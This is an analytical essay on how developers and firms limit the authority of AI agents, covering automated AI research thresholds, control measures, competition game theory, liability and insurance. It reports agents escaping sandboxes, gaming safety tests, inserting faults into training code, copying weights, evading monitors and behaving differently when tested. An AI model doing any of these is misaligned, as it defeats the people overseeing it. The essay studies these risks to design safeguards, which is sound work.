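Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, it is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, calling an overall speedup of more than 2 plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

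On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Cotra had already concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for safety in practice, but the episode shows how hard it is to tie permissions to a measured speed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company that limits access only once research is fully automated may therefore act too late.

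### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have described similar aims, but their figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that another leading laboratory also disclosed that AI was increasingly building its successor, in the same week that Anthropic published its 26% estimate.

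Google's parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates half of Google's new code, though much of that code is unrelated to AI research. A more specific example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of the code behind its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An agent doesn't need control of Gemini's training run to do this sort of work. It can use a copy of the code and a program that measures speed, and engineers can check the new version before they use it.

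### Restrictions that leave agents most of the cycle

A developer can give agents a separate cluster of chips with its own copy of the training code and no connection to the main systems. Agents can then complete all 16 cycles a day in the earlier example, and people decide which results to adopt. The main drawback is that methods that help small models sometimes fail on large ones, so people have to arrange the larger tests. The developer also can't move idle chips between projects as freely. Finally, the developer has to make sure the separation works, because AI agents have already got out of test environments, and European regulators have asked developers about it.

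A compute quota limits what agents can do inside the cluster. An agent with 1,000 chip-hours a day, at $3 each, can waste at most $3,000 a day and can't secretly train a leading model. It would have to request more compute whenever a promising result needed a bigger test, but such requests could be rare enough for a person to consider each one properly.

A limit on the whole laboratory's research compute would slow research much more. In Tadepalli's model, a company whose labour grows tenfold makes progress ten times as fast if its research compute also grows tenfold, but only 3.5 times as fast if that compute stays the same. Halving research compute with the same labour slows progress by 27%. Such a limit slows research whether people or agents do it. It leaves more time for checking, but it doesn't stop an agent from inserting a fault into the training code.

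Having people review code before the company merges it into the version everyone uses addresses that danger more directly. The difficulty is again the volume of work, which Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, according to 智东西. Suppose agents propose 5,000 changes a week and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of more than 60 full-time people. If only 2% of the changes affect the scoring of answers, the choice of training data or the agents' own permissions, reviewing those would take 50 hours.

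Reviewing only the sensitive files would save nearly all the review time, but the company would have to know which files are sensitive. A change to a general-purpose file that the scoring program uses could alter the scores without anyone editing the scoring program. The company could catch some of these changes by having the protected code run on its own fixed copy of every file it needs, though this would take more maintenance.

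Withholding the next model's weights from an AI agent mainly prevents theft. An agent that could copy the weights might run the model elsewhere, beyond the company's control. The agent can do many experiments without reading the weights, by submitting a training job and receiving the scores. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. It designed these controls largely to stop human thieves, but they also work on agents. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a page of test scores leaves almost at once, but a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days. Withholding the weights does hinder research into how models work internally, which requires looking at the weights.

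If an agent can see the safety tests while it changes the training code, it may find changes that help the model pass without making it safer, even if the agent is only pursuing a better score. A separate team can hide the tests and report only whether the model passed, but the agent then has less information for fixing a failure. Keeping agents out of safety work altogether would be a bigger loss. In Anthropic's experiment, agents closed 97% of the gap on a safety problem, and without that help people could have worse ways of checking the next model. Agents could instead develop new tests in the separate cluster, while people choose which ones to use and keep some of their own.

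Companies also rely on monitoring their agents. Anthropic now publishes a measure of how well it can oversee and interrupt its agents' actions, along with figures on how it allocates compute. It plans to place outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to its own risk teams'. METR has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems by trying to get past them. Monitoring slows work only slightly, but it is a weaker limit than denying agents permission, because somebody has to recognise a harmful change to the training code in time to stop it.

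Together, these restrictions would let agents run small experiments without waiting, while people kept control of the main training code, the large runs and the tests. They don't settle what to do about a method that works well in every small experiment but that no person understands. The developer can refuse to adopt such methods, but it loses more by refusing as AI's research moves further ahead of its own researchers. Whether it can accept that loss also depends on what competing laboratories do.

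### If most of AI's value lies outside research

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by automating research. They estimate that private research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Including public research, the figure is about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

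They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks medical scientists do required only abstract reasoning. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples or directing studies. They expected AI to automate many jobs that are more routine before it could do all of a researcher's job.

Epoch AI expects compute to become the limit on AI research, because new ideas are of little use without experiments. It cites an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7. If labour and compute in AI research had the same elasticity and were equally important at the start, unlimited labour with fixed compute could speed up progress at most about fivefold. Cotra's and Tadepalli's equations use an elasticity of 1, which implies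 no such ceiling. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

The example of medical scientists is a poor guide to AI research, where every step of the cycle runs on a computer. METR's findings also count against the prediction that automating AI research alone would probably not speed up progress dramatically. But a doubling is within the fivefold ceiling. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic needed much more research compute to achieve it, that supports Erdil and Barnett's view of compute. Their claim about where most of the value lies could be true even if they underestimated how soon AI would do research.

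If so, keeping AI away from training code and large training runs would lose a small part of AI's value, while limits on ordinary work would lose more. Suppose research provides 20 of every 100 units of that value. A restriction that halves AI's value in research then loses 10 units, while one that removes a quarter of its value in other work loses 20. People who want to restrict AI should then worry more about the losses from requiring approval in payments, customer service and the running of machines, because those losses are spread across the whole economy.

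Better models also make AI more valuable in ordinary work, so if restricting AI research delayed those models by years, much of the other 80 units would arrive late. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to improve mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure, rather than because researchers think harder. If they are right, a developer could keep people in charge of the training code without delaying better models, or the rest of the economy, for long.

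## Would those who limit AI authority lose to those who do not?

A laboratory that keeps AI away from its training code gives up some speed, as does a firm that makes a person approve every large payment. Both can accept being slower while their competitors keep the same limits. Whether the limits are stable depends on what happens when one competitor drops them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify the conditions that matter.

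### Two firms with the same limit

Imagine two bookkeeping firms whose AI agents may not pay large invoices without a person's approval. Three quantities determine whether the limit lasts:

- b is what a firm gains by lifting its limit while its rival keeps the limit, mostly by winning customers with lower prices.
- d is what a firm saves by lifting its limit once its rival has done so, because it stops losing customers.
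- h, as before, is the expected harm that falls on the firm itself.

Suppose b is £4 million a year and d is £6 million. The table shows one firm's result, in £ millions, relative to what it earns when both firms keep the limit. If both lift it, neither takes customers from the other, and competition makes them pass their savings on to customers, so each firm is left with only the harm.

| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival lifts its limit |
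|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its limit | 0 | −6 |
| Firm lifts its limit | 4 − h | −h |

Restraint by both firms is stable when h is at least b, because neither gains by lifting its limits first. Once both have lifted their limits, that outcome is stable when h is at most d, because neither gains by restoring them alone.

If h is 7, each firm keeps its limit whatever the other does, because lifting it is never worth more than 6. If h is 2, each firm lifts its limit whatever the other does. Both then lose 2, although both would prefer that neither had lifted.

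If h is 5, both firms keeping their limits and both lifting them are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how much the firms trust each other. Let p be the probability, in one firm's opinion, that its rival will keep its limit. By lifting its own, the firm gains 4p + 6(1 − p) on average and loses 5, so it should keep its limit if p is at least one half. An inspector who could show each firm that the other was keeping its limit would therefore give both a reason to keep theirs. If h is 2, the inspector would not change either firm's choice in a single round, because each firm gains by lifting even when it is sure that its rival will keep its limit.

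Firms usually compete for years, though, so a rival can respond. At an h of 2, a firm that secretly lifts its limit gains 2 a year until its rival finds out and follows, and loses 2 a year from then on. It therefore comes out ahead only if it hides the change for more than half the time they compete. Fast detection can sustain restraint even where firms would lift their limits if they competed only once. This stops working near a known end, such as the launch of a product that will decide the market, because the rival's response would come too late to hurt.

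If d < h < b, one firm lifts its limit on AI authority and the other keeps it. The market could then have both a cheap, risky firm and an expensive, careful one, as long as enough customers wanted each.

### More rivals and weaker rivals

Trust is harder to maintain among many firms. Suppose one defector is enough to cost every other firm £6 million, and each rival has an independent 95% chance of keeping its limit. With one rival, p is 95%. With ten, the chance that all of them keep the limit is 60%, and with 14 it falls to 49%, which is too low for restraint at an h of 5, even though each firm is as trustworthy as before.

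Firms also differ in how much they can lose. A start-up with £2 million of assets can't lose much more than that, however much damage its agents do, so its h is at most about 2. It may also have more to gain than an established competitor. The firm most likely to lift a limit first may therefore be one that couldn't pay for the damage.

Finally, a bookkeeping firm can't see what its rival permits its AI to do. It sees the rival's lower prices, which might come from lifting the limit on AI authority or from better software. If it wrongly assumes the rival lifted the limit, it may abandon its own.

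### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher competition, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

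A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the cut brings in εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

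s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and both µ and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. Its expected payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if the enmity is 1 and 40% if it is 0.5.

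The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Less enmity between teams makes it safer, as does a higher µ, which makes skill count for more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

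The model is weaker evidence about ordinary business than these percentages might suggest, because it assumes that one team wins everything and that every precaution slows a team down. Two bookkeeping firms can both stay in business for decades, and some limits, such as taking away a password an agent never uses, do not slow the work. The model also leaves out agreements and inspection, although Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could use trust and agreements to avoid the outcome. It fits automated AI research best, where being ahead can help a laboratory get further ahead.

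The information in the model is about capability. A firm can take more risks when it learns that a rival is nearly as capable, but it can be reassured by learning that the rival still keeps its limits on AI authority, as in the bookkeeping game with h at 5. Laboratories that want to cooperate would therefore do better to reveal their limits than their progress, if they could separate the two.

### When everyone means well

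Someone might lift a limit without any selfish motive. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take a step alone that affects everybody. If each acts on personal judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for all.

Suppose letting AI run its own training would be a mistake, and five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten laboratories, it is 65%. If the five laboratories instead followed a majority vote, the chance of a mistake would be under 1%.

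*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The highest bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less, so a careful bidder bids lower. A laboratory could reason in the same way. If its judgements are right 90% of the time and safe and unsafe steps are equally common, it can be 90% confident in its own view that a step is safe. But if four equally good laboratories have independently judged the step unsafe, the odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. However, the laboratory has to know why the others held back, because they may only be slower.

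Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that people who could each act alone should defer more to the group. The reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that they concede the historical record does not support this. Deference also gives little protection if all the laboratories make the same mistake, which is likely when they read the same research and would all profit from going ahead. The curse is therefore a good reason to distrust a lone developer's confidence that a step in giving AI authority is safe, but it does not justify trusting the industry whenever its members agree.

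### Limits that companies have loosened

Companies have most readily loosened the rule that a person must approve each action. Anthropic did so with Claude Code's auto mode, and it has also given Claude more access to Anthropic's internal services. Its reasons, such as users tiring of approval requests and models becoming more reliable, would also apply to a firm with no competitors, so the limits would probably have weakened even without competition.

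Research laboratories have handed routine steps to AI while keeping the largest decisions for people. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that agents had taken over much of the work of solving researchers' technical problems. OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz doubts that this arrangement can last, and says his main disagreement with the company is over the assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool".

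Banks have kept a firmer limit. JPMorgan, for example, has refused to admit outside agents. In the terms of the game, a bank's h is high because it may have to refund stolen money, and its d stays low until customers start leaving for a rival that admits agents.

### Waits and pauses

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The accident probably raised OpenAI's estimate of h, but it is harder to tell how long such an effect lasts once the fault is fixed.

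Anthropic announced a more specific limit on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed when it would start training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said that no incident had prompted this and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

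Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 120 days. A 14-day wait could lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and probably by much less, because the previous model can keep doing the work. A 90-day wait could lengthen it by up to 75%. The Straits Times interprets the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The choice is consistent with a firm that would accept a long delay if everyone did but only a short one alone, though Anthropic says it may extend the wait.

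Amodei believes that restraint can also spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits prefer it for that reason, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. He writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. In the game, this works like a reward for keeping a limit and makes lifting it less attractive. Amodei has a commercial interest in the theory, and he admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

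### What safety policies say about rivals

Some developers' rules allow for the possibility that rivals won't adopt similar safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

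Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company went further and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

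These clauses can help maintain restraint, because a firm has less to gain from loosening its safeguards if it expects rivals to follow. But if one firm loosens them anyway, the clauses can lead others to do the same. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's slows this process but doesn't stop it. If the rival keeps lowering its standards to compete and the stricter firm stays only one step above, both end up far below where they started. The clauses mostly concern dangerous capabilities and protection against misuse or theft, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to limits on authority.

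### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model should fail a task rather than get around the rules, and *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it must not resist shutdown or hide its reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

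A customer would notice the drawback of this ranking sooner than the benefit. Suppose Microsoft's model completes 95 of 100 tasks and stops at the other five because it lacks a permission, while a competitor's model completes 98 by getting around the missing permission in three of them. A buyer who compares completion rates will prefer the competitor's model, unless the test also counts broken rules.

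Microsoft hasn't yet had to make that choice. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, so it is evidence of what the company intends. The code also works by shaping how a model behaves, so, like the instruction that Yue's email agent lost, it can fail in ways that withholding a permission cannot.

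### A limit that an army wanted removed

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military tested whether a developer would keep a limit on authority when a powerful customer objected. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons.

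President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged this in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

So Anthropic kept its limit and lost the business to a rival, which is the loss that d measures. But OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would provide the models only through the cloud, where it could keep its own safeguards running. If so, the Pentagon changed suppliers without removing the limit. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two companies' restrictions are equivalent, because much of the military's use is secret.

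### Agreeing on limits to capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers adopt limits together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the base-2 logarithm of 8, or three bits.

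A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The company argues for shared rules on the grounds that careful laboratories would otherwise fall behind, as in the game. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

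Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could game it. Loss covers only the first stage of training, so a cap would also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning afterwards.

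Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, since developers working under one would try harder than the developers of these models did to find other ways to improve them.

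These proposals concern capability, not authority. A model well below any perplexity limit could hold a company's bank password, while one far above it could work in a sealed computer. Capability and authority are connected indirectly, because OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and monitoring also makes it reasonable to let an agent act.

The exchange is nevertheless some evidence that rivals can coordinate. Each company published figures that laboratories usually keep secret. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In the racing model, such openness can increase the danger, though it is hard to see how the companies could agree on a limit without it. So far neither has accepted a common limit,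 which would require them to give something up.

### Which limits can a rival check?

Agreements about authority would need a different kind of inspection, and some limits would be much easier to check than others.

| Limit | What an outsider could check | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cap | The model's predictions on agreed texts | Improve the model in later stages of training |
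| 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor | Internal records of which model did which work | Describe the work as something else |
| Cap on an agent's spending | The bank's records | Use an account at another bank |
| No permission to change the main training code | Permission settings and the log of changes to them | Grant the permission between inspections |
| Approval by a person | Whether reviewers reject bad actions planted among real ones | Keep a reviewer who approves everything |
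| A model trained to accept human control | Its behaviour in tests | The model may behave differently in use |
| No fully autonomous weapons | Contracts and military records, where these are open | Change the software that waits for a person |

Authority is hard to check mainly because it can change quickly. A developer needs months and many chips to train a more capable model, but an administrator can give an existing model new permissions in seconds and remove them before the next inspection. An AI on a sealed computer and an agent with a bank password may also run identical software, so an inspector cannot learn what a model is allowed to do by examining the model itself.

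An inspector who examined a random sample of a company's agents would probably miss the only one with access to the main training code. Starting from the training code and listing everyone and everything that can change it would work better. A practical advantage of limiting only critical authority is that a few critical systems are easier to inspect than many agents.

Spending limits are easier to check because the bank enforces the cap and keeps its own records, though a rival would still need the bank or a regulator to confirm them. For training code, the nearest equivalent to the bank is an outside evaluator working inside the laboratory. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants legislation to require them. If evaluators could see every permission change on the day it happened, a laboratory that lifted its limits would have hardly any time to benefit before its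 rivals could learn of it. But the evaluators would have to be free to tell those rivals, and they could not check a laboratory or an army that refused to let them in.

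## What would make restraint pay for those who practise it?

An evaluator inside a laboratory can show rivals that the laboratory is keeping its limits, but the laboratory also needs a reason to keep them. In the game between the bookkeeping firms, that reason was a high h, the expected harm to the firm itself. Anything that makes firms bear more of the damage their AI does could therefore sustain restraint, even without an agreement between rivals.

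### The loss a firm causes and the loss it bears

Suppose a software company's agent changes settings in its customers' ordering systems. A bad change costs $100,000, nearly all of it in the customers' lost sales. The company's contracts require it only to refund its $1,000 fee. One change in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer catches half of the bad ones, and each review costs $5.

By the review condition, a review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $50. But only 50 cents of that loss would fall on the company, so the company will drop the review. Over 10,000 changes, dropping reviews leaves the company an average of $45,000 better off and its customers $495,000 worse off.

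Review becomes worthwhile for the company once its share of the loss reaches $10,000, or 10%. Laws, insurers and customers can raise that share, or a regulator can require the review whether or not it saves the company money.

The gap can also close if customers have less to lose. If they kept good backups and a bad change cost them only $8,000, a review would prevent an average loss of just $4, and dropping it would be right for everyone.

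### Making firms pay for what their AI does

Liability makes a firm compensate the people it harms, but some victims never notice the harm, can't trace it to the firm or decide that suing isn't worth the trouble. If the software company were liable for the other $99,000, review would save it money as long as customers recovered that amount in at least about one case in 11.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said they couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal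 called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. If only one misinformed customer in 50 brought a similar claim, each wrong answer would cost an airline about C$16 on average, which gives it little reason to check the answers. The ruling holds firms responsible for bad advice, but because the chatbot only gave information, it doesn't settle how courts will treat an agent that signs a contract or moves money.

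The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses, so it wouldn't help the software company's customers. It is more likely to influence the makers of cars and insulin pumps than the makers of office agents.

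The law cannot recover more from a firm than the firm owns. Suppose a company with $2 million of assets runs an agent that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the company's expected loss is only $200, because it can lose no more than its $2 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $10,000 a year would save society ten times what it cost, but it would save the company only $200 a year. Liability is therefore a weaker incentive for critical authority, where the possible harm is largest, than for other uses.

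### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could fix part of this. If the law required the company to hold $1 billion of cover before it gave its agent that much authority, an insurer would charge at least $100,000 a year. The company could then save most of the premium by paying $10,000 for the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can tell which customers have the safeguard. If it charges everyone the same, companies have less reason to buy the safeguard than they would without insurance, because the insurer pays for the accidents.

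Insurers are currently moving in the other direction. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. According to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions are also spreading in policies that cover professional mistakes.

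Lyons says insurers are cautious because they have little history of AI losses on which to base prices, and because one error can produce thousands of claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

An insurance exclusion puts more of the loss back on the firm, which should make the firm more careful if it knows its cover has changed. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says many firms have lost cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

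The broadest of the new clauses also gives firms no reward for limiting AI's authority. It applies to any system that can create text, images, code or other content, whether it acts or only advises. A manufacturer might lose its cover whether an engineer checks and approves an AI-drafted design or AI runs the factory. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and warns that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

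Insurers similarly excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, and a large market in separate cyber insurance then developed. Some new AI policies may tie cover more directly to control over AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can see an agent's permissions could charge less when those permissions are narrow. But Harbor's $10 million would cover little of the losses if the same fault affected hundreds of customers at once.

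### Duties to keep a person involved

A regulator can require oversight directly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to override or stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan or a job, but most bookkeeping and programming agents fall outside the category.

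The Act originally set most of these duties to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Firms therefore had reason to expect at least another year without them, and some may have delayed spending on preparations.

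Even when such a duty applies, a firm can formally meet it with an employee who approves everything. In the software company's case, a review that costs $5 is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 5% of bad changes. A regulator could check for this by asking what share of planted errors the reviewer catches. The FCA also expects financial firms to be able to control an AI system's risks in real time, which is closer to testing results than to requiring a signature.

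Professional licensing makes reviewers personally bear some of the loss from a bad decision. A doctor who signs a harmful prescription, or an engineer who approves an unsafe bridge, can lose the right to practise. That gives them a reason to refuse approval even when their employer would rather save the time. Licensing works less well if the employer gives them too many decisions to examine, or if courts treat disagreement with an AI system as evidence of negligence. It also makes services more expensive, so some people go without a lawyer or doctor when an AI system might have helped them.

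### Firms that hold back anyway

Some firms limit AI's authority because their customers or their own managers insist on it. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defence, banking, cars, energy and business software. Several organisations that build safety-critical systems let AI only complete code locally, inside components that people have designed. This is much stricter than withholding critical authority, since it also prevents an agent from writing and testing a whole program in a sandbox.

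The reasons differed between industries. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for one failure in 100 million hours, and said the industry had no way to show that AI met such a target. A bank required a person in the loop for every AI system. Its engineering lead said this slowed the bank down but was a deliberate trade for lower risk. An architect in defence surveillance said people won't use a system that gives very different results when they do the same thing twice.

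A test of an underwater vehicle shows what such firms fear. Engineers extended the vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle it went off course, and its automatic kill switch stopped it. The vehicle was worth $5 million, so its owner had good reason to fit the switch. Where the firm itself would pay for an accident, h is already close to H, and the firm needs little legal pressure to practise restraint.

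Firms without an outside regulator were less strict but kept some limits. Business software companies gave agents a lot of authority to write and check code, but generally little in the products customers used.

The study is good evidence that restraint can coexist with capable AI, but weaker evidence that it will last. Nearly everyone interviewed kept a person in the loop, but many expected to loosen supervision as their confidence grew. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, and organisations with careless practices may have been less willing to talk. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* summarises a 2025 report, based on a survey of more than 2,000 people, which found that too much supervision can cancel the benefits of autonomy and too little can damage a firm's operations and reputation.

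Customers can reward restraint only if they can recognise it. American hospitals bought a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

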